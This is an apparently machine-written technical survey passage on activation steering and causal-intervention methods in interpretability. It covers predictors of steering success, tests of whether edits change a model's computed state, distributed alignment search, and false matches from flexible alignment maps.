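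Shafran and Geva split the effect of a small edit into three factors. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, r a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token, and Jv the change in all the token scores caused by a vector v. The change in the concept's probability is then approximately

σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv),

where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its probability. They call the factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is low if the rest of the network barely reacts to v. Alignment is low or negative if the network reacts but favours the wrong tokens.

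Responsiveness depends only on the context. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so it is 0.5 when P = 0.5 but only 0.01 when P = 0.0001. The same vector can therefore have one-fiftieth of the effect when the concept is very unlikely, no matter how well a probe detects it. In tests with 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

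Mean differences had 26% more capacity than probe weights of the same length, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding. But the direction that best promotes a concept changed from one context to the next, so no fixed vector can align well with it in all of them.

### Predicting whether steering will work

The simplest predictors of how well steering works use only the activations used to compute the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* projected activations with and without a behaviour onto the line through the two groups' means. Across 36 datasets, when the groups overlapped less on this line, steering worked better and backfired on fewer examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found similar correlations across model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

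This is compatible with the result on instruction conflicts, where the most separable direction steered badly. The predictors measure separation along the mean difference, whereas that direction, a discriminant, could also separate the outcomes by cancelling noise. The medical errors fit the predictors' pattern, because the spread within each class was two to four times the gap between the class means.

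Other predictors help choose the layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that the best layer depends strongly on the concept, so tests at a fixed layer can make steering look unreliable. Its predictor identifies, before any steering, the layers where examples of a concept point in a consistent direction.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) instead predicts whether steering will work at a given layer from whether the unembedding can already decode the concept there. If it can, mean-difference steering should work. If only a nonlinear probe can decode the concept, mean-difference steering should fail, and if even that probe can't, no steering method should work. The paper tested these predictions on 24 families of concepts. The rule doesn't hold in general, because function vectors steer well from early layers where the unembedding decodes nothing useful. It assumes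 that the model's output responds almost linearly to the added vector, which is more plausible near the last layer.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* uses a classifier to predict, from the first few tokens of a steered answer, whether the edit will be too weak, successful or too strong. The classifier relies on a comparison of the activations with and without steering at several layers. On concepts that it hadn't seen, its macro-F1 score (an average over the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect) was about 0.7. The direction in which the activations had moved was more informative than the distance.

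This classifier is mainly useful for finding a good strength with less computation. Using it to choose 20 strengths to try for each prompt and concept achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It still requires running the steered model briefly at every strength, so unlike the other predictors, it can't predict in advance whether a vector is worth trying.

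## How can one show that an edit changed the state the model computes from?

An edit can produce the intended output without changing the world state that the network computes from. Suppose a network reads a list of switch flips and outputs whether a stairwell lamp is lit. The flips leave the lamp lit, but after an edit the network outputs "unlit". The edit may have changed the network's stored state of the lamp, or it may only have raised the score of the word "unlit".

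Flipping a switch once more after the edit distinguishes the two cases. If the network now stores "unlit", its output should be "lit" after the flip, but if the edit only makes the word "unlit" more likely, the output stays "unlit".

Let s be the true state, s̃ the edited value and m the next event in the world. If an edit changed the state the network computes from, the network should predict m(s̃), the result of applying m to the edited value, for every possible m. If the edit only pushes the network towards one answer, the network gives that answer whatever m is, and if the network ignores the edit, it predicts m(s). The edits to Othello-GPT passed part of this test, because the predicted moves followed the rules of the game on the edited board, but the comparison covered only the next move.

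### A walk with a hidden bit

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) runs the test on a task with eight states and four moves. Each state has a visible coordinate, which takes one of four values, and a hidden bit. The visible coordinate depends only on how many times each move occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on the order of the moves.

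One version of the task uses the quaternion group, whose eight elements are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k. We can think of the symbol as the visible coordinate and the sign as the hidden bit. Since ij = k but ji = −k, making two moves in the opposite order can lead to the same symbol with the opposite sign. The other version uses the dihedral group, which consists of the eight symmetries of a square. In both versions the hidden bit h follows the rule

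h′ = h + c(m, v) (mod 2),

where c is 0 or 1 and depends on the move m and the visible coordinate v. The hidden bit is therefore much like the lamp. Each move either flips it or leaves it alone, and the visible coordinate determines which moves flip it.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move before giving its final answer. This training taught the model to keep a running record in its text, so the experiment can't show that an ordinary language model keeps such a state on its own.

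For the test, they supplied a correct record up to some point and edited the activation at the token for the current hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28. The edit was

h̃ = h + Π_U(μ(s̃) − μ(s)),

where h is now the activation, μ(s) is the average activation in state s, and s̃ is the same state with the hidden bit flipped. Π_U projects the difference onto a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional residual stream, which makes this a rank-16 edit. The printed token kept its old value. Since the added vector depends on the current state, this isn't a single fixed steering vector.

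When the edit used the learned subspace, the model's next hidden bit matched the result of applying the move to the edited state in 80% of cases for the quaternion group and 91% for the dihedral group. When the edit used a random subspace of the same size, or only the directions outside the learned subspace, agreement was about 2%, and the model almost always continued from the original state.

An edit that only pushes the output towards one letter could still be right about half the time. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and swapped the next move for one that should lead to the other hidden bit. The correct result for the actual move beat the alternative by 0.57 and 0.68, whereas a fixed push would give a gap of zero. These gaps mean the model gave the correct result for the actual move about 79% and 84% of the time.

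The edited activation might also already contain the next answer, since the prompt lists all the moves in advance. To test this, researchers transplanted an activation from another sequence that was in state s̃ but whose next move led to the opposite hidden bit. The model followed the current sequence's next move in 80% of cases for the quaternion group and 90% for the dihedral group, and the other sequence's next move in the rest.

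The results were stronger in a second model, Mistral-7B, after the same kind of fine-tuning. Agreement was 93% and 94%, and the gaps in the two controls were between 0.84 and 0.89.

A probe at the edited token read the hidden bit perfectly in every model, because the bit is the printed token. But in the original Qwen model, and in a version that Shih and colleagues fine-tuned only on final answers, the same edit left the next hidden bit at chance. A variable can therefore be perfectly decodable at a token where editing it has no useful effect. The comparison is a little one-sided, since neither model had learned to write the next state.

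The edit also worked when the model wrote its own record, although less reliably for the quaternion group. Agreement on the next state was 90% for the dihedral group but 66% for the quaternion group, below the 70% threshold that Shih and colleagues had set in advance. The final answer followed the edited state in 85% of dihedral cases and 72% of quaternion cases. These figures cover only records that were correct up to the edit, which were 77% of the dihedral records and 46% of the quaternion records. The effect probably persists partly because the model writes down the new state and can read it again later.

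Editing one dimension instead of 16 was enough for the quaternion group. The dihedral group needed two, because editing the leading direction alone failed. Shih and colleagues also looked for the route by which the edit takes effect. They scored each edit by how often the model followed the edited state minus how often it followed the original. In the quaternion model, blocking one attention link at layer 22 reduced this score from 0.595 to 0.035, which they call a 94% reduction. However, blocking the link didn't fully undo the edit. A score near zero means that the model followed the two states about equally often, and the score would have been about −0.96 if the edit had had no effect.

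### Steering that works only at an unnatural size

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation. They first built one for the quaternion walk, and it produced the intended next bit 64% of the time, not far below the state edit's 80%. But only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace, so edits with similar effects on the output can change very different parts of the activation.

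Ordinary language tasks have no known update rule to test against, so Shih and colleagues asked a weaker question, whether a successful function vector recreates the activation the model would naturally have when doing the task. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. The "correct" prompts gave each example its proper answer, and the "shuffled" prompts matched the same answers to the wrong examples.

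They edited the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompts and measured how far the right answer gained on an alternative. In the table, 1 is the gain from copying in the activations from the correct prompt at the edited layer and every later one:

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
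| Activation from the correct prompt, at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The "natural size" is the distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. The full-strength vectors were 77 times the median natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Llama, only the past-tense vector worked, but in Qwen the vector for another task worked at least as well. So in Qwen, successful steering is weak evidence that the vector encodes the past-tense task.

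This is good evidence that the function vectors didn't work by restoring the natural activation at the edited layer, but it doesn't show that the models lack a task state. Shih and colleagues tested one layer per model, in two settings they had chosen because steering worked there. They changed only the last token, so attention could still bring in information from the shuffled examples.

The choice of layer also makes the transplant's failure less surprising. The edits were at layers 7 and 8, but the attention heads whose outputs make up the function vectors are all in layer 13 or later, so the correct prompt's activation may not yet have contained what those heads add. A transplant just after those heads would be a fairer test.

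When Shih and colleagues added a vector and subtracted it a few layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared. Much of the effect survived only if they waited until about layer 22 in Qwen or layer 18 in Llama to subtract the vector, so the early layers had evidently not turned it into a lasting task state. In another experiment, they changed the prompts to assign the correct answer to a different label. The unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering didn't, so the vectors don't simply encode "give the correct answer".

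### Reading and steering a robot's progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) name three levels of evidence in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They studied π0.5, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Their variable was task progress, measured as the share of the task's duration that remains.

- **Weak decodability** means that a linear probe is accurate on new inputs of the same kind as its training data.
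- **Strong decodability** means that the same probe stays accurate, without refitting, when someone changes the input in a way that changes the variable.
- **Steerability** means that changing the probe's reading by editing the activation makes the model act as it would if the variable had really changed.

Progress was weakly decodable, with an R² of 0.95. To test strong decodability, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the images the same. The probe's output hardly changed, even though the robot in the images had made no progress with the apple.

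Bhardwaj and colleagues then fitted a new probe at a later layer and included swapped instructions in its training data, labelled as "no progress yet". This probe did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary inputs fell to 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, but the result falls short of their own definition, because they trained the probe on the same kind of swap they tested it with, and it could succeed just by detecting that the instruction doesn't match the scene.

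The first probe failed to reflect the instruction, but it may still describe quite accurately what this robot does. In a separate test, the robot reached for the original object in all ten episodes despite the swapped word.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to steer the robot by editing the first layer along the probe's weights to advance progress by 20% of the task, but this failed. Probes at all later layers showed no change, and the robot's movements didn't become those of a later stage. The researchers tested only one direction, one layer and one strength, so other edits might work. The probe was still useful for monitoring. By detecting when progress stalled, it distinguished normal episodes from disturbed ones with an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out tasks.

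### Swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base's activation with the same part of the source's, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength. The researcher also writes down an algorithm that the network might implement, and replaces the matching variable in its base run with the value from its source run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after these swaps.

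Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2, h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2.

The output is "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source be (1, 1). In the algorithm, replacing the base's x1 with the source's gives (1, 1), so the output should become "true". If we swap h1 instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". This swap fails because no single unit stores x1. If we first rotate the activation back by 20 degrees, its first coordinate is exactly x1, and swapping that coordinate changes the output to "true", which shows that the network does use x1.

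In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues learn it by gradient descent, a method called distributed alignment search. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes it as learning a matrix R with a few columns of length 1 at right angles to each other, while the network itself stays fixed. The edit is

h̃ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base).

Training adjusts R until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. It therefore selects the subspace by its effect on the output, whereas a probe's direction depends only on how well it predicts the variable. The swap also sets the component in the subspace to a value produced by a real input, although the edited activation as a whole may still be unnatural.

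Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, with both pairs equal or both unequal. At the first layer, swaps for the two equality relations reached 1.00 accuracy on the training data, while swaps of individual neurons reached at most 0.73. Chance was about 0.50.

A perfect score does not prove that the network stores the variable being tested. In a BERT language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding one of the words. The network stored the words there and could compute the relation between them later.

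### Maps that are too flexible

The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that recodes the activation before the swap. Some variables have nonlinear codes, so it is tempting to allow nonlinear maps too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, one can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. Their theorem assumes that:

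1. There are countably many possible inputs.
2. Different inputs always give different activations at every layer.
3. Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable.
5. The network gives the correct outputs.

Each input produces a different activation, so an arbitrary map can work like a lookup table. It can find the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable from that input, and, for each swap, choose an activation that produces the desired output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

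This also happens in practice. With a flexible nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% accuracy on the equality task in a network with random weights. In Pythia language models with random weights, they reached nearly 100% on a task about who receives an object in a sentence. As a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, linear maps followed its performance more closely than nonlinear maps did. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, so testing on new data can expose some false matches.

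*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that how flexible the map should be depends on what we want from the explanation, especially whether it predicts behaviour in new cases. The paper also lists three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The edited hidden bit illustrates the third condition, because it contradicts the real sequence of moves and the model's next answer is wrong in exactly the way the rule predicts.

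Even linear maps can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can combine a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Suppose an activation (g, n) encodes the gender of a sentence's subject, with g = −2 for "man" and g = 2 for "woman". Later layers use only n, and produce a plural verb if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for both.

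Swapping only the component along (1, 1), with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, changes the activation from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives (0, −3), and the verb stays singular. Both results therefore fit the rule that women take plural verbs, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb.

The paper finds this false rule in the real language model Pythia-1b, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It also reports a plausible case in Llama-3.1-8B, where swaps in a learned subspace seemed to control whether the model carries a one when adding two-digit numbers. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed that subspace, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The subspace combined one direction that separates sums with a carry from those without and another that adds or subtracts ten. A model can sometimes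 compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that addition doesn't need the subspace.

The direction that adds ten works for many different sums, so even an effect that varies correctly with the input can be spurious. The group walk edit could have the same problem. Flipping the current hidden bit always flips the next one, whatever the move, so an edit that only inverted the model's next answer would pass both controls. Shih and colleagues built their edit from average activations and didn't train it to produce particular outputs, which counts against this explanation. Editing the visible coordinate would be a harder test, because that coordinate determines which moves flip the hidden bit.

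### Matching claims to evidence

High interchange accuracy supports a match between network and algorithm on the pairs tested, but, as *PLOT* (2026) notes, doesn't by itself establish an exact one. The other tests have similar limits:

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe is accurate on new inputs of the same kind | The variable, or something correlated with it, is linearly decodable |
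| The same probe stays accurate when the input changes so that the variable changes | The activation tracks the variable under that kind of change |
| An edit changes the output as intended, and equally long control edits don't | The direction controls that output |
| An edit has the same effect on behaviour as a real change in the variable | The edit can stand in for the variable in the behaviour tested |
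| Swaps in a learned subspace give the predicted outputs on new kinds of input | The algorithm predicts how the network responds to those swaps |
| Removing the subspace harms the task more than removing random ones | The network's normal computation depends on something in the subspace |
| Later steps apply the world's rules to the edited value, for different next events | The network can compute from the edited value as a state |
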